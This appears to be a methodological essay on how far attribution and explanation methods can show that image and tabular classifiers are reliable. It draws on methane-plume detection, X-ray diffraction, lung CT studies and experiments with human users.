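Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested whether different networks use the same pixels. They ranked the pixels of 2,000 images by their relevance to one network, kept a chosen share of the highest-ranked ones, blackened the rest, and gave the images to another network. VGG16 and VGG19, two similar convolutional networks without skip connections, did about as well on each other's pixels as on their own. But the VGG networks reached only 82% on the 99% of pixels most relevant to a ResNet-50, compared with about 90% on the top 99% of their own. Nyiri and Gibaru conclude that the VGG networks and the ResNet-50 use different pixels.

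The test needs better controls to support that conclusion. Before any pixels were blackened, VGG16 and the ResNet-50 gave the same category for only 1,178 of the 2,000 images, compared with 1,464 for VGG16 and VGG19. Blackening roughly 500 pixels per image could also disturb a VGG network, wherever those pixels are. Blackening 500 random pixels would measure this effect, and using only images that both networks classify correctly when complete would remove the earlier disagreements.

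With some changes, the exchange would also work between a network and a forest. The analyst keeps the part of a methane patch that is most relevant to ResNet-18, fills the rest from a patch over similar ground, and recomputes the 41 features. If the forest still classifies the patches about as well as before, the pixels most relevant to the network contain most of the evidence that the forest needs. To test the network on the forest's evidence, it is easier to work with whole channels. The analyst keeps the channels used to compute the forest's most important features and swaps the others.

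### Following a model through training

Retraining, randomisation and removal all describe finished models. A claim about the learning process requires copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints.

In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) analysed a ResNet-50 every 40 training steps as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. They first grouped the finished network's internal features into 32 recurring local patterns, such as the corner of a 7. They measured how strongly the network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted each pattern at each checkpoint, then used regression to relate changes in these strengths to changes in the network's confidence in each digit.

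The network learned to separate 7 from 2 and 6 early, and from 1 and 9 only later, because 1 and 9 share more patterns with 7. When Li and colleagues retrained the network, it learned to distinguish 7 from 2 differently. The first network began with the corner at the centre right of the 7, and the second with a dot at the upper centre. The second network also mistook more 7s for 2s. Li and colleagues attribute the change to the random order of the training images. The order in which a network learns patterns may therefore differ between training runs, so checkpoint studies also need repeated runs.

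The regression shows only that patterns and confidence changed together, so Li and colleagues also tried an intervention. They identified a pattern that the second network associated sometimes with 7 and sometimes with 2, and trained the network for one more pass on only images that lacked it. Confusions between the two digits fell to an average of 9.8, compared with 14.8 after a pass on the full set of images. This supports their account, although leaving out images also changes the training set in other ways. The method can also miss a cue that the network used early in training and later stopped using, because the patterns come from the finished network.

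### A proposed test of the albedo claim

Kurchaba and Schuit suggest that residual networks use albedo more fully than tree models. The test proposed below would check whether they do.

The analyst first trains ten ResNet-18s, ten random forests and ten XGBoost models, each on a new random sample of the training patches. The analyst then replaces albedo in every test patch and records the average change in each model's output. The snow channel has to change with it, because it is computed from a blend that includes albedo. The null values come from twenty sets of models trained on shuffled labels.

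The next step is to retrain all the models without albedo, which means removing four features from the table and the albedo and snow channels from the images. If $A$ is the average ROC-AUC of a family with albedo and $A^-$ the average without it, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (A_{\text{net}} - A^-_{\text{net}}) - (A_{\text{tree}} - A^-_{\text{tree}}).$$

If removing albedo lowered the networks' accuracy from 0.935 to 0.905 and the forests' from 0.925 to 0.915, $D$ would be 0.02, so albedo would add more to the networks' accuracy than to the forests'. The 562 test patches are barely enough to detect this difference, because the standard error of $D$ is about 0.01 if the scores with and without albedo have a correlation of 0.8. Cross-validation on all 8,883 training patches would reduce the standard error to about 0.0025.

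| Outcome | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| Swapping albedo affects networks more than trees in nearly every training run, and $D$ is clearly positive | Supports it |
| The effects of the swap vary so much within each family that the ranges largely overlap, and $D$ is near zero | Refutes it as a general difference between families |
| Swapping albedo affects networks more, but $D$ is near zero | Networks rely on albedo more without gaining more accuracy from it |
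| Swapping albedo affects both kinds of model about equally | The difference in rank probably came from the attributions, for example from dividing albedo among four features |
| Untrained networks rank albedo just as high | The published ranking is not evidence for the claim, whatever the other tests show |

Even the first outcome would not show what the networks use albedo for. Rotating the albedo channel tests whether its position relative to the methane matters. Another test is to add a feature that measures how closely the plume's edges follow edges in the albedo, then retrain the trees. If the trees now perform as well as the networks, the original table lacked that information, just as the domain-name forest lacked information about hyphens.

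The networks could also be using albedo to recognise places. If their advantage from albedo disappears on test patches from places not in the training set, they probably memorised the training sites.

Repeating the swap on saved checkpoints of ResNet-18, and on XGBoost after every 50 trees or so, would show when the reliance on albedo develops. A random forest has no comparable history because its trees grow independently. Training steps and added trees are not equivalent, so the analyst should compare the two models at points of equal accuracy. If ResNet-18 starts to rely on albedo while its accuracy at new places is still rising, it is probably learning something about artifacts in general. If the reliance grows only after that accuracy has levelled off, the model has more likely memorised sites.

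## What an explanation says about reliability

A network that memorised its training sites could have perfectly accurate attributions and still be wrong about plumes everywhere else. Kurchaba and Schuit, however, citing earlier work, write that explainability "ensures that model outputs are reliable" or shows under which conditions a model is the best choice.

"Reliable" could mean that the explanation describes the model correctly, that the model uses sensible cues, or that the model will be right about new images. A correct explanation may show that the model uses poor cues, and a model that uses sensible cues may still be wrong about new images.

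A correct explanation can show that a classifier relies on a bad cue. The maps traced a horse detector's score to a copyright tag, and editing out the tag confirmed that the detector was using it.

A model can also use sensible cues and still be wrong. Suppose a tree model rejects a patch whenever the correlation between methane and aerosol near the plume is above 0.5. An expert would approve of this rule, because a high correlation often means a retrieval error. But if a coal mine emits dust along with its methane, the mine's real plumes might have a correlation of 0.6, and the model would reject them all.

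A model can also be right without using sensible cues. One that recognises places can classify new images correctly for years, as long as they come from the same places. Kurchaba and Schuit hope that explanations will reveal differences between plumes and artifacts that experts do not yet know about. If explanations can do this, an unfamiliar cue may be either a discovery or a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the explanation alone.

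The methane paper gives advice on the conditions under which each model is best, but it bases that advice on the accuracy scores, not the attributions.

### Cues that accuracy scores missed

Explanations have a good record of finding problems. They led researchers to the copyright tag, the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs and the "www." prefix in domain names, and edits then confirmed that the models relied on these cues. The domain-name classifier's near-perfect accuracy had not revealed the problem.

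When X-rays hit a metal, its crystals scatter them into a pattern of bright rings or spots, called Bragg reflections, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. In an October 2026 materials science study, two networks used these patterns to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms, alpha and beta, in the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026), Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published the comparison in *Communications Materials*. Both networks had earlier training on ordinary photographs, and one also had training on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

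Both networks were accurate in conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections. The robustness tests are stronger evidence because an attention map cannot show that changing the noise would change the network's classification.

Noise can predict the composition of an alloy, possibly because patterns recorded in the same session share a background and have similar compositions. A network could then use the background to guess the composition. Simulated patterns would break that link if their background were unrelated to the composition. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator to generate patterns for this alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

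Other researchers had judged similar networks by their errors alone. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V* describes networks trained on 3,008 experimental patterns. On 1,100 patterns from another dataset, the average error in the beta fraction was within 0.016, and the paper concludes that such networks have "a remarkable level of reliability". A low error on a separate dataset is good evidence of accuracy on similar data, but it doesn't show which part of the pattern the network used. (Nor does the 2026 result show that these earlier networks relied on noise.)

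### When the maps look right

Finding a bad cue in an explanation is informative. Failing to find one is much less so.

*Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) describes a network that identifies crystal symmetry from X-ray patterns. The researchers computed integrated gradients along each pattern, averaged their absolute values within each class, and found that classes with similar crystal structures had similar attribution profiles. They took this as a sign that the network had learned physical rules rather than artifacts of the dataset.

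The profiles could look like this even if the network had learned nothing. Integrated gradients tend to assign large absolute attributions to inputs far from the baseline, here the tall peaks, whatever the network's weights are. Similar crystals have similar peaks, so their profiles would group together anyway. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on making such explanations more dependable, warns that they often follow irrelevant signal intensity instead of the peaks associated with the answer. Repeating the grouping with an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the data.

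The most direct way to test whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts is to plant shortcuts in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artifacts to training images, including a small tag and a background blur, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing the artifacts, especially the blur, to someone who did not already know about them. Attribution methods also wrongly suggested that models relied on artifacts they did not use.

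Attribution maps can miss a shortcut partly because they show where the evidence lies, which helps less with a blur across the whole background than with a tag in one place. A shortcut may also appear in only a few images. If 2% of photographs have a tag, someone who looks at the maps for 20 random photographs has a 67% chance of seeing none with the tag. Sorting the maps for a whole class into groups, as in the search that found the aeroplane borders, helps with rare shortcuts but not with those that have no specific location.

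*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) later tested explanation methods on an easier task. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a photograph classifier and ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained them. The methods still often failed to highlight the triggers.

### Lung scans: similar answers, different maps

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) compared three classifiers of lung CT images from a single source: a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 pretrained on photographs, and a vision transformer. Their accuracies were 97.91%, 98.61% and 93.75%, respectively. For every pair of models, the correlation between predicted probabilities was about 0.99, but the correlation between LIME explanations was only 0.22 to 0.25, even though all three used the same division of each image into segments.

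Poudel and Veksler conclude that the models reach nearly identical answers through fundamentally different visual reasoning. The low correlations alone don't establish this, because LIME samples at random and two runs on the same network can differ. If two such runs had a correlation of 0.4, two networks that relied on exactly the same regions would also reach only 0.4, and an observed 0.25 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.6. Repeated LIME runs on each network, and on retrained copies of it, would provide the baseline needed to interpret the low correlations.

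The paper also reports that the models' attention fell mostly inside the lungs when they were right, and on the chest wall or background when they were wrong. If anything, this suggests that the correct predictions had sensible reasons, so it is not evidence that the models were right for the wrong reasons. Two models can also rely on different segments of a lung when both segments contain signs of disease.

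The pattern is based on few errors. The three accuracies are consistent with 3, 2 and 9 mistakes on a test set of 144 images, although the stated share, a tenth of the 1,190 scans, would be 119. How well a map can warn of an error also depends on how often correct predictions have similar maps. If 10% of the 418 correct predictions also had their attention outside the lungs, they would produce about 42 false warnings, compared with 14 for actual errors, so three out of four warnings would be false.

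Poudel and Veksler propose that hospitals check explanation maps against anatomical boundaries before using a model, and reject any model that fails, however accurate it is. The check makes sense as a reason to investigate a model but is weak grounds for approving one, because a model can base its prediction on the lungs and still be wrong about what is in them.

### Larger and more accurate models

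Two studies from 2026 tested versions of the idea that explanations improve with accuracy. If explanations did improve this way, choosing the most accurate model would also give the most informative explanation.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained 11 networks, from a DenseNet-121 with 7 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million. They used three datasets (two of chest X-rays and one of cats and dogs), five explanation methods, and three random seeds. Each dataset has masks that show the diseased area or the animal. Two scores compare the explanations with these masks. One measures how well the highest-ranked pixels match the mask, and the other measures the share of positive attributions that fall inside it and the share of negative ones that fall outside.

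In most comparisons, smaller networks matched or beat larger ones. Pretraining on other images usually improved accuracy but did not consistently make the explanations match the masks better. For some accurate models, the explanations had almost no overlap with the masks.

Overlap with the mask may be low because the model uses a shortcut outside it, because the explanation misrepresents the model, or because the mask leaves out legitimate evidence. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the mask covers only 1.4% of the image on average, so randomly chosen pixels would also have an overlap near zero. Conversely, an edge detector could score well on a clear picture of a cat without using the network. A score based on masks therefore mixes whether the explanation is correct with whether the model's cues are sensible.

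Göller, Amjad and colleagues (*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, 2026) followed VGG16, ResNet50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny through training. They trained each network on ten sets of photographs, then analyzed ten checkpoints per run from three of the sets, giving 90 models with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They explained each model with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which describes what a network detects as a set of recurring visual concepts.

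Whether explanations became more reliable as accuracy rose depends on the measure. For ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, removing the concepts that CRAFT ranked highest hurt predictions more as accuracy rose, which suggests that the ranking had become more faithful. But CRAFT's explanations changed less when random numbers replaced the weights, which suggests that they depended less on what the models had learned. Grad-CAM's faithfulness had no consistent trend. Its maps for VGG16 and ResNet50 became more sensitive to small changes in the image as accuracy rose, although the paper's abstract reports a decrease for ResNet50.

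For the methane models, a slightly higher ROC-AUC is therefore no reason to trust ResNet-18's attributions more than those of the trees.

### A score of zero for the feature that decides the output

Even exact Shapley values can mislead someone who wants to know whether a prediction is secure. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two features and four equally likely inputs:

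| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Whatever the value of $x_2$, the output is 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and changes when $x_1$ is set to 0, so $x_1$ determines this output.

The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. Revealing $x_1$ first adds 0.25 and revealing it second subtracts 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Revealing $x_2$ first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its value is 0.25. Because the features are independent, switching between independent and conditional filling doesn't change these values. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for models with smooth outputs.

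Létoffé and colleagues also report how defenders of SHAP respond. In one quoted passage, the defenders acknowledge the method's limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Other researchers recommend that subject experts check the results. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigor, and that experts are prone to error when checking complex models. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

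A better defence of Shapley values than their popularity is that they measure each feature's average contribution to the output, not which features determine the output. The zero is a correct average of +0.25 and −0.25. The cancellation also disappears across all four inputs, where the mean absolute Shapley values are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Ranking $x_2$ first is reasonable, since $x_2$ moves the output by 2 whenever $x_1$ is 0. With independent features, only a feature that the model ignores can have a Shapley value of zero on every input.

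The objection is therefore more serious for explanations of single predictions than for rankings over a whole test set. An expert who sees an albedo attribution of zero for one methane patch cannot conclude that the classification would stay the same if the albedo changed.

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a value $v(S)$ that is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the old and new definitions on 11 datasets, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree to 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation, but that claim is too strong for the decision trees. The disagreement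 doesn't show which definition is better, because they measure different things.

The new definition also has a practical problem. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. Continuous features, which include most of those for methane, would then all get nearly equal credit, as with conditional filling. The analyst can avoid this by accepting near matches, which the definition of Marques-Silva and colleagues allows.

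### How people use explanations

An explanation can also affect reliability by influencing the person who reads it. Two experts check every methane detection before publication, and a good explanation might help them catch the classifier's mistakes.

Experiments with simpler models suggest that showing people how a model works may not help them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants in a series of experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Only some participants could see how the model worked, but everyone got the same predictions. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, which the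 researchers suggest was because the extra information overloaded them.

Information about past performance can help more. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI system's performance described in one of five ways. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Participants made better decisions when the description covered earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the system was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better.

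That study did not test attribution maps, so it can't show that a track record works better than a map. But it does suggest trying software that shows the methane experts, next to each detection, how often the classifier was right about, say, the 40 most similar patches that people have already checked.

Showing both experts the same map could also lead them to make the same mistakes. If each expert independently misses 10% of false plumes, the share that both miss is only 1%. If a persuasive map misleads both experts about the same plumes, it could rise to 10%.

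### Choosing tests of reliability

Testing a model under the conditions in which people will use it gives more direct evidence of reliability than an explanation does. The most important condition to test is often a change of place or equipment. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes models for photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and sound to picture tissue, that can score highly by recognising which machine made the image. If 90% of the diseased images come from one machine and 90% of the healthy ones from another, a model that only recognises machines is 90% accurate. At a clinic with only the first machine, that model would classify every patient as diseased.

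This would show up in images from a third machine but never in random test images from the same machines. Poudel and Veksler mention a similar result for chest X-rays, where classifiers that attended to the edge of the image did well on benchmarks but failed at other hospitals. Differences can arise even when laboratories set out to do the same thing. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes four laboratories that tested the same catalyst to measure how much their results varied. For methane, new conditions include new regions and new versions of the retrieval software, since an update could shift the aerosol or albedo values.

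Error rates by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose 50 of the 562 methane test patches are coastal, and a model classifies 30 of those and 448 of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 85% overall but 60% on coastal patches. With only 50 patches, the 95% interval for the coastal figure runs from about 46% to 74%, so the test set can support only a few such comparisons. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) breaks errors down by type for a classifier of crystal symmetry, and finds that the classifier mostly mistakes the correct group for a closely related, less symmetric one, as one would expect when noise hides fine details of the diffraction pattern.

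A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the patches it rates at 0.8 should be plumes. Attributions can't show whether a model is calibrated, because they add up to its output whether or not that output is justified. Calibration also depends on the mixture of cases. If a methane model is calibrated on a training mixture in which 68.5% of patches are plumes, but only 30% of patches in daily use are plumes, then a patch it rates at 0.8 in daily use has a probability of about 0.44 of being a plume. This assumes that plumes and artifacts look the same as they did in training.

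Planting a shortcut in the training data tests the explanations as well as the model. For a fair comparison of trees and networks, the shortcut has to remain detectable after the data are converted to features. One option is to lower the quality value slightly in 30% of the artifact patches used for training. The analyst trains ten models with the shortcut and ten without it, confirms that the first ten rely on it, and gives all the explanations to reviewers who don't know which are which. If the reviewers flag eight of the models with the shortcut and one of those without it, their failure to find a problem in the real models is some evidence that there isn't one, but it is almost no evidence if they flag four and three.

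There is rarely time or data for every test, and an explanation can help decide which to run first. The published methane attributions suggest these:

| Prominent input | Possible weakness | Test |
|---|---|---|
| First network's score (all explained models) | The second step repeats the first step's mistakes | Error rate on artifacts with a high plume score |
| Quality value (trees) | The model depends on one version of the retrieval software | Patches from a later version |
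| Land fraction (trees) | The model does badly on coasts | Error rates by surface type |
| Albedo (ResNet-18) | The network recognises places | Patches from regions absent from training |

The first test may be the most urgent, because the first network has already classified every patch that reaches the second step as a plume. If the second model mostly accepts patches with high scores from the first, it helps least with the false detections that look most like plumes.

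ResNet-18 needs a test on new regions whatever the attributions show. Even if albedo turns out not to matter, the model could recognise a place from several channels together without any of them ranking near the top.
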